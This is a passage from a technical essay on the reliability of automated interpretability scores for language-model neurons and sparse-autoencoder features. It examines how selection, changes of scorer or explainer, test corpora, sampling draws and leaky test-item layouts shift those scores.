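where c(k) is about 1.16 for 5 candidates, 1.97 for 25 and 2.25 for 50. On new passages, only a share t² / (t² + n²) of this gain remains. With t = 0.15 and n = 0.05, picking the best of 25 adds 0.31 on the passages used for choosing, of which 0.28 remains on new ones.

Choi and colleagues measured this loss for 100 neurons. Scores on new text were highly correlated with scores on the selection text, but they differed by 0.04 on average and were usually lower. This difference is small relative to the scores but larger than the difference between Llama 70B and Claude in Paulo and colleagues' simulation results. The published scores for all 458,752 neurons include this bias because Choi and colleagues computed them on the selection text. Rescoring every neuron on new text would have taken 116 GPU hours.

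Selection also affects the human baseline. Choi and colleagues had four experts write descriptions and chose the one whose descriptions scored well most consistently. This person, one of the researchers, spent about 3.6 minutes on each of 100 neurons, could check drafts with the simulator, and wrote an average of three descriptions per neuron, while the automated method wrote 25. The automated score of 0.61 against the human 0.55 is a fair result for the complete method, but it doesn't show that a single automated description is better than a single human one. People scored higher than the models in the GPT-2 XL study and in Paulo and colleagues' simulation results, where the models had no such selection step.

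Scoring on new text removes the luck but not any bias the scorer has toward certain wordings. The lecture slides raise the possibility that the explainer and the simulator might come to use a private language. Choi and colleagues had a related concern because they had trained their simulator on descriptions by a similar explainer. It could have learned patterns that people can't interpret and given high scores to descriptions that make less sense to them. They therefore repeated the comparison using Llama 3.1 70B, without any such training, as the simulator. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones, and the automated ones scored higher on 65 of the 100 neurons, down from 75. Most of the lead remained, so the trained simulator can't be the main reason for it.

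Users read the description of one particular feature, so knowing that the best description wins on average isn't enough. For 49 features with two or more descriptions stored on Neuronpedia, Chen finds the best description on one set of passages and checks whether it is also best on another set.

### Training the explainer on its own score

The next step is to train the explainer on the highest-scoring descriptions. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. The original model needed about 150 candidates per neuron to match the fine-tuned one with 50. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the fine-tuned model's best descriptions of 8,000 neurons, and it scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini.

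Llama 3.1 8B was the weakest explainer in Paulo and colleagues' comparison, but after fine-tuning it scored higher than a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini. An explainer's size or release date therefore doesn't determine its score. The power-law curves also level off at a higher value for the fine-tuned models than for the originals, so one explainer's plateau isn't the limit on how well the neurons can be explained.

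SAEExplainer is trained with a different score. The explainer reads a feature's direction in the subject model instead of passages that activate the feature. He et al. first trained it on GPT-4o mini's descriptions from Neuronpedia. They then sampled several new descriptions per feature and had a language model write texts from each one. A description's score was the feature's highest activation on any of those texts. Further training made the explainer more likely to produce high-scoring descriptions and less likely to produce plausible ones that scored lower.

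GPT-4o mini described one feature of Gemma 2 9B as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about HTML based on this description gave an activation of 0. SAEExplainer's description named the Dart programming language and a particular library, file and class. A sentence containing all of these gave an activation of 135.5, higher than the feature's highest listed activation of 80.6.

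The second description is much better, since the feature seems to be about Dart and not web development in general. But the training score depends only on the strongest of the texts, so a description can score well by listing powerful triggers. It could leave out most of what normally activates the feature without lowering its score. Generative accuracy is similar to the training score, so SAEExplainer's lead on it is the least informative of the three leads in the table above. Its 4.6-point lead over GPT-5 on the output score is more convincing, because the training didn't target that score.

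Some newer explainers keep learning while they are in use. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) stores its successful revisions, works out general rules from them and applies these to later features, so the explainer that describes the thousandth feature is different from the one that described the first. To run the same explainer on an older SAE, a research group would need the stored rules as well as the model, and would have to stop the agent from adding to the rules during the run.

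## When the scorer changes

Suppose a research group keeps its old descriptions and test passages and replaces only the scorer. The features are the same as before, and so are their descriptions. Any change in the score then comes from the measurement alone:

shift = S with the new scorer − S with the old scorer

If a new scorer gives the same descriptions higher scores, the scores have inflated, but that doesn't make the new ones less accurate. A weak scorer can misread a good description that a stronger one may score correctly. Even so, a group can't compare old and new scores on one chart unless it knows how much the change of scorer shifted them.

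### Larger simulators

Bills and colleagues tried simulators of different sizes on GPT-2 XL neurons. According to Atkinson and Feucht, simulators improved with size but did not reach human performance. GPT-4's scores for some of the 2023 descriptions were therefore probably too low, and a later simulator could raise their average score of about 0.15 even if the descriptions stayed the same.

In the earlier example "cost £5 or €6", a simulator that predicted 9 on both currency signs and 0 elsewhere scored 0.98. A weaker simulator might interpret the description correctly but place the activity less precisely, predicting 6 on each sign and 4 on the number after it. Its score is 32 / √(50 × 37.3) = 0.74. In detection, both models would label the passage as activating the feature, so the result wouldn't show the difference in skill.

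Paulo and colleagues found that simulation scores rose with stronger scorers. The same experiment covered fuzzing and detection. The table gives the median scores.

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

Inflation is clearest in simulation, where the median score rises at each step. About three quarters of the descriptions reach 0.29 with Claude, but only half do with Llama 70B. Fuzzing scores don't change between those two scorers, and detection falls by 0.02 with Claude. Detection scores are also more spread out with Claude, where the lowest quarter are 0.58 or less, compared with 0.63 or less for Llama 70B. This may be because a better scorer follows a vague description more faithfully to the wrong passages, but Paulo and colleagues don't test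 this.

In the Llama 8B row, Paulo and colleagues report the same fuzzing and detection medians, and the same ranges for the middle half of the features, as in their comparison of explainers, where Llama 8B wrote the descriptions. Replacing the explainer and replacing the scorer are different experiments, so all six numbers are unlikely to match by chance. Someone may have copied the entries between tables, or Llama 8B may have filled both roles in one experiment. The text doesn't make clear which happened, because it introduces the scorer comparison under a heading about explainers. The simulation ranges for Llama 8B do differ between the two tables, so those figures probably come from separate runs. For fuzzing and detection, only the comparison between Llama 70B and Claude is safe to use.

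Claude's higher simulation scores seem to reflect greater skill at simulation. Paulo and colleagues measured how well simulation scores agreed with the other scores on 100 features, first with Llama 70B as the simulator and then with Claude. The rank correlation with fuzzing rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and with detection from 0.31 to 0.38. The correlations with embedding and surprisal rose by similar amounts. If Claude had only raised scores across the board, there would be no reason for the agreement to improve. But 100 features is a small sample, and the four correlations aren't independent evidence.

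Fuzzing scores can change with the scorer. Among the runs that Chen collected from Neuronpedia, 500 GPT-2 small features each had one fuzzing run by Gemini 2.0 Flash, stored in February 2025, and one by Llama 3.1 70B, stored a month later. The average balanced accuracy was 0.864 with Gemini and 0.812 with Llama, so a chart by date would show a fall of 0.05 in a month. On a separate set of 50 features, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.858 and its successor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.841. That difference is too small to show that the successor is a worse scorer, but it doesn't suggest that scores rise steadily with newer scorers either. The items in these runs also contain cues that reveal many answers, so the scores reflect the scorers more than the descriptions.

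### Re-scoring the 2023 descriptions

OpenAI's 2023 release contains GPT-4's description of each GPT-2 XL neuron, the test excerpts, the true activations and GPT-4's prediction for every token. Researchers can therefore run a new scorer on the same descriptions and excerpts three years later. Chen sampled 400 neurons and first recomputed GPT-4's scores from its stored predictions. The recomputed scores matched the published values for all 400.

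The main new scorer was Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026. Jev takes a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. Chen asked Jev how well each token fitted the description on a ten-level scale, and used the probability-weighted average of the levels as the prediction, much as in the original method. The other scorers included Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the original all-at-once prompt.

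| Scorer | Mean simulation score, 400 neurons |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, as published in 2023 | 0.160 |
| Jev, ten-level scale | 0.197 |
| Jev, four-level scale | 0.191 |
| Jev, two-level scale | about 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.125 |
| Two open models of the same type as Jev | 0.012 and 0.000 |
| Jev, ten-level scale, shuffled descriptions | 0.017 |

Jev's average score is 0.037 higher than GPT-4's, with a standard error of 0.006, and its score was higher on 256 of the 400 neurons. The average rose by almost a quarter from 2023, although the neurons and their descriptions were unchanged. The median rose more, from 0.099 to 0.169. A pilot with 40 neurons had found a difference of 0.025 that Chen could not distinguish from zero, so it takes a few hundred neurons to detect a shift of this size.

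The scale matters as well as the model. With only two levels, "not the described thing" and "the described thing", Jev keeps about half of its lead over GPT-4. Describing a pipeline as "scored by Jev" without giving the scale therefore omits a setting that makes a difference of nearly 0.02. Paulo and colleagues' Llama 70B raises a similar problem, since most of their experiments used a version compressed to 4-bit weights, and another group might run the full one.

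A newer scorer doesn't always give higher scores. Llama 3.1 8B came out a year after GPT-4 and gives a lower average score, though it is also far smaller. The two open models of Jev's type did no better with the right descriptions than with shuffled ones. If a group had replaced GPT-4 with one of them, its chart would make it look as if GPT-2 XL had become impossible to explain.

Most of Jev's gain came from telling excerpts apart. Because the test pools strong and random excerpts, a simulator can raise its correlation by finding the active tokens inside an excerpt, or by predicting higher values throughout the excerpts where the neuron is more active on average. Chen separates the two:

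r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between true and predicted activations within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's average, and r_b is the correlation between the true and predicted excerpt averages. η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

Suppose a strong excerpt has true activations 2, 10 and 6, and a random one has 0, 0 and 0. A simulator that predicts 0, 2 and 4 for the strong excerpt and zeros for the random one scores 0.75. Adding 3 to each prediction for the strong excerpt, giving 3, 5 and 7, raises the score to 0.85. Both sets of predictions wrongly put the highest activation on the third token instead of the second. The score rises only because the predictions for the two excerpts are further apart.

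For the 400 neurons, the second term of the formula accounts for 0.027 of Jev's 0.037 lead, and the first for 0.010. Jev's predictions differed more between excerpts, with an average η̂ of 0.39 against GPT-4's 0.30. Jev was also slightly better within excerpts, with a correlation of 0.165 against GPT-4's 0.143. The gain between excerpts depends on the descriptions, since it disappears when Chen shuffles them, but it reflects a coarse skill. A predictor that gave every token its excerpt's true average would score 0.288, well above both models.

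The gain doesn't appear in rank correlation, which compares how predicted and true activations order the tokens and ignores the size of the gaps. GPT-4 averaged 0.083 and Jev 0.074, and with the four-level scale Jev scored significantly lower than GPT-4. Rank correlation has its own bias, since it gives the many tokens on which a neuron is faintly active as much weight as the few on which it is strongly active. Both averages are close to zero, so neither model predicts the faint activity well. But a general improvement in reading descriptions should probably have raised both measures.

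Chen also considered whether Jev had an unfair advantage. Jev sees the whole excerpt, while GPT-4 saw only the text up to the token it was predicting. On 100 of the neurons, hiding the later text from Jev lowered its score only from 0.185 to 0.182. It is harder to rule out that Jev saw the true activations in training, because OpenAI's release has been public since 2023 and TypeSafe AI hasn't disclosed Jev's training data.

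Chen planned to include a current language model as a simulator but did not run one, so the 0.037 is the shift from GPT-4 to one unusual scorer. A frontier model from 2026 might add much more, or nothing inside excerpts, but nobody has tested one on these neurons.

### Level and ranking

Researchers often check a new scorer by its correlation with the old one. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for the AutoInterp score. It compared five SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B using GPT-5 mini as the judge, then re-evaluated the scores with the larger GPT-5.

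| SAE design | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Shift | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C²R | 0.9239 | 0.9218 | −0.0021 | 0.94 |
| Batch TopK | 0.9208 | 0.9161 | −0.0047 | 0.89 |
| OrtSAE | 0.9196 | 0.9153 | −0.0043 | 0.81 |
| Matryoshka | 0.9120 | 0.9031 | −0.0089 | 0.89 |
| TopK | 0.8762 | 0.8735 | −0.0027 | 0.94 |

The correlations are between the two judges' scores within each design. Jin and colleagues concluded that the rankings are consistent across judges, and the five designs do keep their order, which is enough for a paper that compares designs using one judge. The paper doesn't make clear whether GPT-5 judged the original descriptions or also wrote new ones. If it wrote new ones, the scores in the table reflect a change of explainer as well as a change of scorer.

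GPT-5 gave all five designs lower scores than GPT-5 mini did, by 0.002 to 0.009. These shifts are small, but so are the differences between designs. With GPT-5 mini, C²R leads Batch TopK by 0.003, and Matryoshka's shift is nearly three times that. If one group published OrtSAE's score with GPT-5 mini, 0.9196, and a year later another published Batch TopK's with GPT-5, 0.9161, readers would conclude that OrtSAE is better, although both judges scored Batch TopK higher.

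With U₁ and G₁ for the old units and scorer, and U₂ and G₂ for the new ones, the difference between two years splits into two parts:

S(U₂, G₂) − S(U₁, G₁) = [S(U₂, G₂) − S(U₁, G₂)] + [S(U₁, G₂) − S(U₁, G₁)]

The first bracket compares the units using the new scorer, and the second is how much the change of scorer shifted the old units' scores. In the example, the first is +0.0008 and the second is −0.0043, which add up to the misleading −0.0035.

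A correlation between scorers gives no information about the second bracket, as with the two judges in the Golden Gate Bridge example. Finding it requires running the new scorer on the old units and comparing the averages.

Changing the scorer can shift scores substantially even when the ranking stays the same. When Choi and colleagues replaced their trained simulator with Llama 3.1 70B, the automated descriptions still scored higher than the human ones, but both averages fell by more than 0.2. That drop is several times the gain from any change of explainer in Paulo and colleagues' results.

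A shift between scorers measured on one kind of unit or text may not hold for another. Chen ran Jev and Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of items. On the GPT-2 XL neurons, Llama's average score was 63% of Jev's. On 49 SAE features of GPT-2 small, it was 81% with the short snippets stored on Neuronpedia and 59% with longer windows of ordinary text. Multiplying Llama's scores by 1.24, the correction for the stored snippets, would leave them far too low on the longer windows, where the right factor is 1.71.

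### One model as explainer and scorer

The same model often writes the explanations and scores them. GPT-4 did both for GPT-2 XL, and Llama 3.1 70B did both in most of Paulo and colleagues' experiments. According to Wang and colleagues, the judge in SAEBench also writes the descriptions. This is convenient, but when a group upgrades its model, the explainer and the scorer change together.

Paulo and colleagues' median simulation scores give a rough idea of how much a larger describer and a larger scorer each raise the score. Descriptions by Llama 8B scored 0.26 with Llama 70B as the scorer. Descriptions apparently by Llama 70B also scored 0.26 with Llama 8B as the scorer, and 0.29 with Llama 70B as the scorer. Paulo and colleagues don't report a score for Llama 8B in both roles. If the two effects simply add, it would be about 0.23, so replacing Llama 8B with Llama 70B in both roles would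 raise the score by 0.06, and only half of that would come from better descriptions.

The effects may not add, because a model might read its own descriptions better than another model's. With two models A and B, and the explainer written first, one can test for such a home advantage by crossing the roles:

home advantage = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − S(A, B) − S(B, A)

If models differ only in how well they write descriptions and how well they score them, the result is zero. A positive result means that models do better with their own descriptions than those separate skills would predict. Three of the four values are available for Llama 70B and Claude. Llama's descriptions scored 0.29 with Llama and 0.33 with Claude, and Claude's scored 0.30 with Llama. The missing value is Claude's score on its own descriptions, and a median above 0.34 would suggest that models do better with their own. Medians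 don't add exactly, so 0.35 would be weak evidence of this, while 0.40 would be strong evidence.

A comparison of explainers can still favour one of them when the scorer is fixed. Van der Ben and colleagues compared Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini as explainers, using Gemini Flash to score both sets of descriptions. This rules out differences between scorers, but Gemini Flash is also one of the explainers. If it reads its own phrasing more easily, the result will favour it.

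The same issue arises in Van der Ben and colleagues' test of wording. To see whether the score depends on meaning or on phrasing, they had Gemini Flash paraphrase each description three times and then score all four versions on the same held-out text. They acknowledge that biases shared by the paraphraser and the scorer may make the scores look more stable than they are, and they suggest repeating the test with a structurally different model.

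Any advantage a scorer has in reading its own descriptions would also distort the change in scores when the scorer is replaced. If a group replaces GPT-4 as the scorer with another company's model but keeps GPT-4's descriptions, the new scorer may be more skilled but lack whatever advantage GPT-4 had from reading its own phrasing. The change in scores combines both effects, so a small change could hide a large gain in skill.

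### Scorers that guess

A scorer can also predict activations using knowledge that isn't in the description. The simplest way to check for this is to give it the wrong description. Jev's average on the GPT-2 XL neurons fell to 0.017 with shuffled descriptions. On the SAE features with longer windows, shuffling reduced Jev's score from 0.331 to 0.013 and Llama 8B's from 0.194 to 0.019, so both scorers clearly rely on the descriptions.

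But this check can miss a lot of guessing, because a scorer that relies on a wrong description will predict activity in the wrong places instead of guessing from other information. Chen trained a small model with about 23 million parameters to predict active tokens from a description and a stored snippet, then removed the description's help in three ways. The full model scored 0.526 on 100 features it had not seen in training.

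| What replaced the description | Share of the full score |
|---|---|
| Blank description, model trained with descriptions | 12% |
| Another feature's description | 31% |
| Blank description, model also trained without descriptions | 83% |

The first two figures suggest that the small model depends mostly on the descriptions. The third shows that a model of the same design can score 0.438 without ever reading one, partly because the strongest activation is usually in the middle of the snippet. Training without descriptions is a better measure of how well a scorer can predict activations from the snippets alone, because blank and shuffled descriptions test what happens when a scorer loses information it normally has. The small model is an extreme case, since Chen trained it on this kind of snippet, but choosing a new scorer because it does well on old items also favors scorers that exploit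 such patterns, though less strongly.

A scorer could also use its knowledge to complete a description that is roughly right. The Gemma feature that Llama described as URLs with query parameters had a simulation score of only 0.19 because the description doesn't specify which part of the URL is active. If a later scorer had learned from published SAE features that such features usually activate on the question mark, and this one does too, the score would jump even though the description doesn't contain that information. Testing a shuffled description wouldn't reveal this, since a scorer told to look for names of months has no reason to predict activity anywhere in the URL.

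Whether such completion counts as inflation depends on who the descriptions are for. If they are for people, a score that rises because the scorer knows more about SAE features than those people do overstates how useful the descriptions are. If they are for other language models with the same knowledge, the higher score may be the right one, but the old and new scores then measure usefulness to different readers.

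## When the test data and settings change

A score can change even when the explainer, the scorer and the features all stay the same, because it also depends on the text, the rule for sampling passages from it and the exact form of each test item. In the score function these are T and R, plus small settings that papers often leave out. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much several of these choices affect the score, and Chen examined how high a rule can score using only the layout of the test items.

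### Four settings, changed one at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues worked with SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model from Switzerland whose SAEs they trained themselves. In the standard setup, the explainer read the ten passages of 32 tokens that activated a feature most strongly, out of 10,000 passages. Gemini Flash then scored the description by simulation, detection, fuzzing and Purity. They changed four settings separately:

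- the corpus, which was the Pile (the mixed text collection that the SAEs had trained on), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or GitHub code
- the random draw, with five draws of ten passages each from a feature's 100 strongest
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini, reading the same ten passages
- the wording, with three paraphrases of every description alongside the original

They summarised each experiment with the intraclass correlation (ICC). Suppose the same features each get a score under several conditions. Part of the variance lies between features, because some really do score higher than others, and part lies within features, because one feature's score moves from condition to condition. Then

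ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance)

An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps the same score in every condition, and 0 means that knowing the feature doesn't help to predict the score. Estimates can be slightly negative when features differ less than the variation between conditions alone would produce. Van der Ben and colleagues follow the convention that values below 0.50 are poor, values from 0.50 to 0.75 are moderate and higher values are good. The table lists Pythia first and Apertus second.

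| Setting changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Wording matters little for simulation and detection, so these scores seem to depend on what a description means. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, but the result mostly held when GPT-4o mini wrote them for Pythia instead, with ICCs of 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection, though purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46.

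Changing the explainer leaves detection scores fairly stable and simulation scores less so, though the averages of both hardly moved. On Pythia, descriptions from Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini had mean simulation scores of 0.740 and 0.753, and mean detection scores of 0.643 and 0.637. Both explainers are small models of similar ability, so the experiment doesn't contradict the larger gaps between weak and strong explainers. Limiting their descriptions to ten words lowered simulation and detection scores on Apertus but made little difference on Pythia.

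The low ICC values across corpora are harder to interpret, because some features are specific to one kind of text. On the Pile, the explainer described one Pythia feature as descriptions of products, services or technical processes, and its simulation score was 0.81. On Wikipedia, different passages activated the feature most, the description changed to disclosures and directives, and the score fell to 0.44. Both scores could be right. But van der Ben and colleagues found that the ICC is poor even between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, and specialised features can't easily explain that.

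The corpus also affects which features get a score. Of the 300 Pythia features sampled, 258 had at least one activating passage in the Pile, but only 215 had one in Wikipedia. Switching the test corpus therefore changes U as well as T.

### What limits the two cheap scores

Van der Ben and colleagues call detection the most stable metric and fuzzing unreliable under every change, but both conclusions depend on how they built the tests.

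Their detection test used ten activating passages and ten non-activating ones, with a yes-or-no answer for each, so one changed answer moves a feature's score by 0.05. Within a single draw of passages, the standard deviation across Pythia features was 0.05 to 0.06, so a typical feature differed from the average by about one answer in twenty. Even a careful scorer would struggle to reproduce such small differences on a new draw. Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages of each kind, which would probably give a higher ICC.

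Average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, and chance is 0.5. Paulo and colleagues' median for Gemma features was 0.76. If hardly any feature scores above chance, there is little difference between features for the ICC to measure. I would read the fuzzing column as evidence about this version of the test, not about fuzzing in general.

The paper describes simulation as making a prediction for every token, but the published prompt calls for one number per text. If the experiments used that prompt, each simulation score is a correlation over a small number of passages, and such correlations vary widely by chance.

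### Redrawing the passages

The most striking row in the table is for random draws. In one case, all five draws led to almost the same description of a Pythia feature, roughly "algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the variation comes from the test passages, not the descriptions, and that checking whether descriptions stay similar can't reveal it.

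An unstable score for one feature need not matter for an average over hundreds. But the averages moved too:

| Mean simulation score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

With 239 features for Pythia and 159 for Apertus, these averages would vary by only about 0.02 if chance affected each feature independently, but they differ by up to 0.65. The draws also rank in the same order for both models, with nearly the same averages, though the models share no features. Something about each draw must affect all the features at once. The random seed may be the cause. If the fifth draw picks the same ranks from every feature's list of 100 strongest passages, any peculiarity of that selection affects every feature in both models.

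A shared shift like this also changes how to read the ICC. Suppose three features score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on one draw and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on the next. Their order and the gaps between them are the same on both draws. But the one-way ICC, the simplest version and the one van der Ben and colleagues used for draws, is only 0.28 because it counts the shift of 0.3 as noise. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing three versions of the ICC. If the version that ignores shared shifts is clearly higher than the version that counts them, they call the one-way ICC "invalid and misleading".

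Van der Ben and colleagues published only the one-way ICC for draws. Based on their averages and standard deviations, removing the shared shift would raise the ICC for simulation to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. So the features' scores are unstable across draws even apart from the shared shift, and the ICC alone doesn't show that shift.

The rule for choosing passages affects the score more than which passages happen to be sampled. When the explainer read the ten most strongly activating passages from the Pile, the mean simulation score on Pythia was about 0.7. When it read ten random passages from the top 100, the score averaged 0.19 over the five draws. A paper that reports only "simulation score, ten activating examples" could have used either rule.

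### Settings against SAE designs

Researchers mostly use these scores to compare SAE designs, so van der Ben and colleagues also scored three designs with every other setting fixed. They estimated how much of the variance in scores came from the design and how much from each setting. In every case, the most influential setting alone accounted for more of the variance than the design did.

| Share of variance (%) | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
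|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different ones, including the 59% for redrawing cited earlier, but the conclusion is the same with either set. Each row adds up to about 100%, with no share left for differences between individual features, so the percentages show the relative sizes of the five sources and not their shares of all the variation in the scores.

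The differences between designs are also inconsistent. Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, had the lowest mean simulation score of the three designs on Pythia (0.60) and the highest on Apertus (0.68). The standard design beat it by 0.15 on Pythia, but the two were practically level on fuzzing. Detection on Apertus is the one case where one design stands out. BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text, scored 0.70 there, and the other two scored 0.62.

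A 0.15 gap between designs may be a real difference if every setting is held fixed. But a reader who finds the two scores in separate papers can't know that the settings matched, and a different draw of passages moved the average by more than 0.15.

### Averages and rankings

To see whether the best features stay the best, van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features under one condition with the ten highest under another. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on either list. With N features and lists of length k, two random lists have an expected overlap of about

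k / (2N − k)

which is 0.02 for 250 features and lists of ten. Their measure, called lift, is the observed overlap divided by this chance level, so 1 means no better than picking features at random.

For detection on Pythia, the lift was 43 when only the wording changed, meaning that about nine of the ten features were the same, and 2.1 when the draw changed. For simulation, it was 28 across wordings, 12 across explainers and 0.8 across draws. A shared shift in scores can't explain the changes in ranking, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged.

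Across explainers, detection was fairly reliable over the whole range of features, with an ICC of 0.75, but poor at finding the best ones. Its lift was only 2.6, which is about one shared feature in ten. Detection scores come in steps of 0.05, so many features probably tie near the top, which would make the top ten partly arbitrary.

This is a serious problem for someone who uses scores to choose features for inspection, for steering a model or for tracing how it computes an answer, because the luck in each chosen feature's score stays in the result. One remedy is to average several draws. If the reliability of one draw is ICC, the reliability of an average over D independent draws is

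D × ICC / (1 + (D − 1) × ICC)

For detection on Pythia, where ICC is 0.18, it takes 14 draws to reach 0.75.

Errors specific to each feature mostly cancel in an average. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 over the five draws and between 0.66 and 0.69 over the four corpora, and the mean fuzzing score was just as steady. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore say that averages look stable while individual features don't. For these two metrics, a group could follow the average from year to year without being able to say which features are best. For simulation and Purity, even the averages depend on the draw. Mean Purity on Pythia ranged from 0.30 to 0.62, and testing more features doesn't remove a shift that they all share.

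The study used the same scorer throughout, though the scorer is one of the things most likely to change between years. Each condition covered only 100 to 267 features from one layer of each model, and the experiments didn't test every combination of settings, so van der Ben and colleagues call their variance estimates approximate.

### How a test item can reveal its answer

Van der Ben and colleagues treated the test items as a source of noise, but the items can also reveal the answers. In Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs for GPT-2 small, Chen's rule of checking for a mark on the middle token beat the language-model scorers. That cue comes from how the software builds the passages.

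For a feature that activates on currency signs, for example, each run has 20 activating passages and 5 silent ones. To build an activating passage, the software finds the token with the highest activation and keeps the eight tokens on each side, so that token is always the ninth of 17. It then marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the passage's highest.

A silent passage has no active tokens to mark, so the software chooses positions at random. The number of marks is the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. Before each silent passage, the software resets its random-number generator to the same starting value, so the marks fall in the same places every time. With invented activations, four items might look like this:

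| Passage | Active tokens | Marked tokens | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "£" in a price list | 9th (7.0), 10th (1.5), 11th (0.9) | 9th | Yes |
| "€" in a travel guide | 9th (6.0), 12th (2.4), 13th (0.5) | 9th, 12th | Yes |
| A soup recipe | None | 3rd, 6th, 14th | No |
| A football report | None | 3rd, 6th, 14th | No |

Someone who couldn't read English could get all four right by checking for a mark on the ninth token. Counting the marks works too, since the silent passages have three and the activating ones have fewer. In the real GPT-2 small runs, the silent passages averaged 3.6 marks and the activating ones 1.9.

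Chen rebuilt the marks from the current code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. If Chen inferred the wrong version, only the positions of the marks in the silent passages would change. That would affect the ninth-token rule but not the rule that counts marks.

Centring the passages would also distort simulation scores. Suppose a feature is equally active on the middle token of 20 passages and inactive everywhere else, including in five silent passages. A simulator that predicts 1 on every middle token and 0 on all other tokens gets a correlation of

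r = √( (1 − π) / (1 − π + κ²) )

Here π is the fraction of tokens in the middle position, 1/17, and κ is the standard deviation of the activations on those tokens divided by their mean, 0.5. The correlation is 0.89 without any description. On the actual passages for 500 features, the same rule averaged 0.73. On the 49 features where Chen also ran Llama 3.1 8B as a simulator, Llama scored 0.39 with the real descriptions and the rule scored 0.72.

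OpenAI's 2023 data contain a simpler cue, because the files list each neuron's five strongest excerpts first and the random ones after them. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in the first five excerpts and 0 for the rest averages 0.227 over Chen's 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, against GPT-4's 0.160, and beats GPT-4 on 287 of them. It does this only by separating strong excerpts from random ones, as in the earlier examples of pooled correlation. GPT-4 never saw the order of the excerpts, so this result doesn't suggest that it cheated. Chen also chose the rule after seeing the data, which makes it look a little better than a rule fixed in advance would. Still, 0.160 is a low score on a test where a rule based only on excerpt order scores 0.227.

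### Natural windows and the question of harm

To remove the position cue, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text for 49 features of the same GPT-2 small SAE. Each feature had about five windows in which it was active, with its strongest token at a random position, and five random windows. The middle-token rule scored 0.003, and the best single position, chosen afterwards, scored only 0.015. A simulator can still raise its score by telling active windows from random ones.

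While building the windows, Chen found another setting that can ruin a comparison. Language models often receive a special marker at the start of a text, and this SAE had trained on activations from text with the marker. The typical correlation between Chen's activations and Neuronpedia's stored values was 0.08 without the marker and 0.98 with it. Without the marker, the SAE treats the first real word as an outlier, and that one position accounts for a median of 84% of the total activation. This error changes the true activations that every scorer is meant to predict, so a resulting low score would seem to come from a bad description.

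Jev, the commercial decision model that Chen used to re-score OpenAI's 2023 descriptions, averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on the natural windows. It scored lower on the natural windows for 44 of the 49 features. The position cue may account for part of the drop, but the natural windows are also longer and have a larger share of silent text. Chen partly checked the effect of length by joining stored passages in groups of four, which made texts of about 74 tokens. Jev scored 0.476 on these, so length alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The joined texts still had a strong position cue, with activity at the middle of each piece.

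The cue doesn't seem to have changed which features look best. Before running the analysis, Chen set a rule for deciding that the cue had done harm, which was that Jev's scores on the stored passages should agree with the middle-token rule more closely than with Jev's own scores on the natural windows. The rank correlations came out the other way:

| Jev's scores on the stored passages compared with | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
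|---|---|---|
| The middle-token rule on the same passages | 0.51 | 0.23 to 0.72 |
| Jev's scores on the natural windows | 0.73 | 0.53 to 0.87 |

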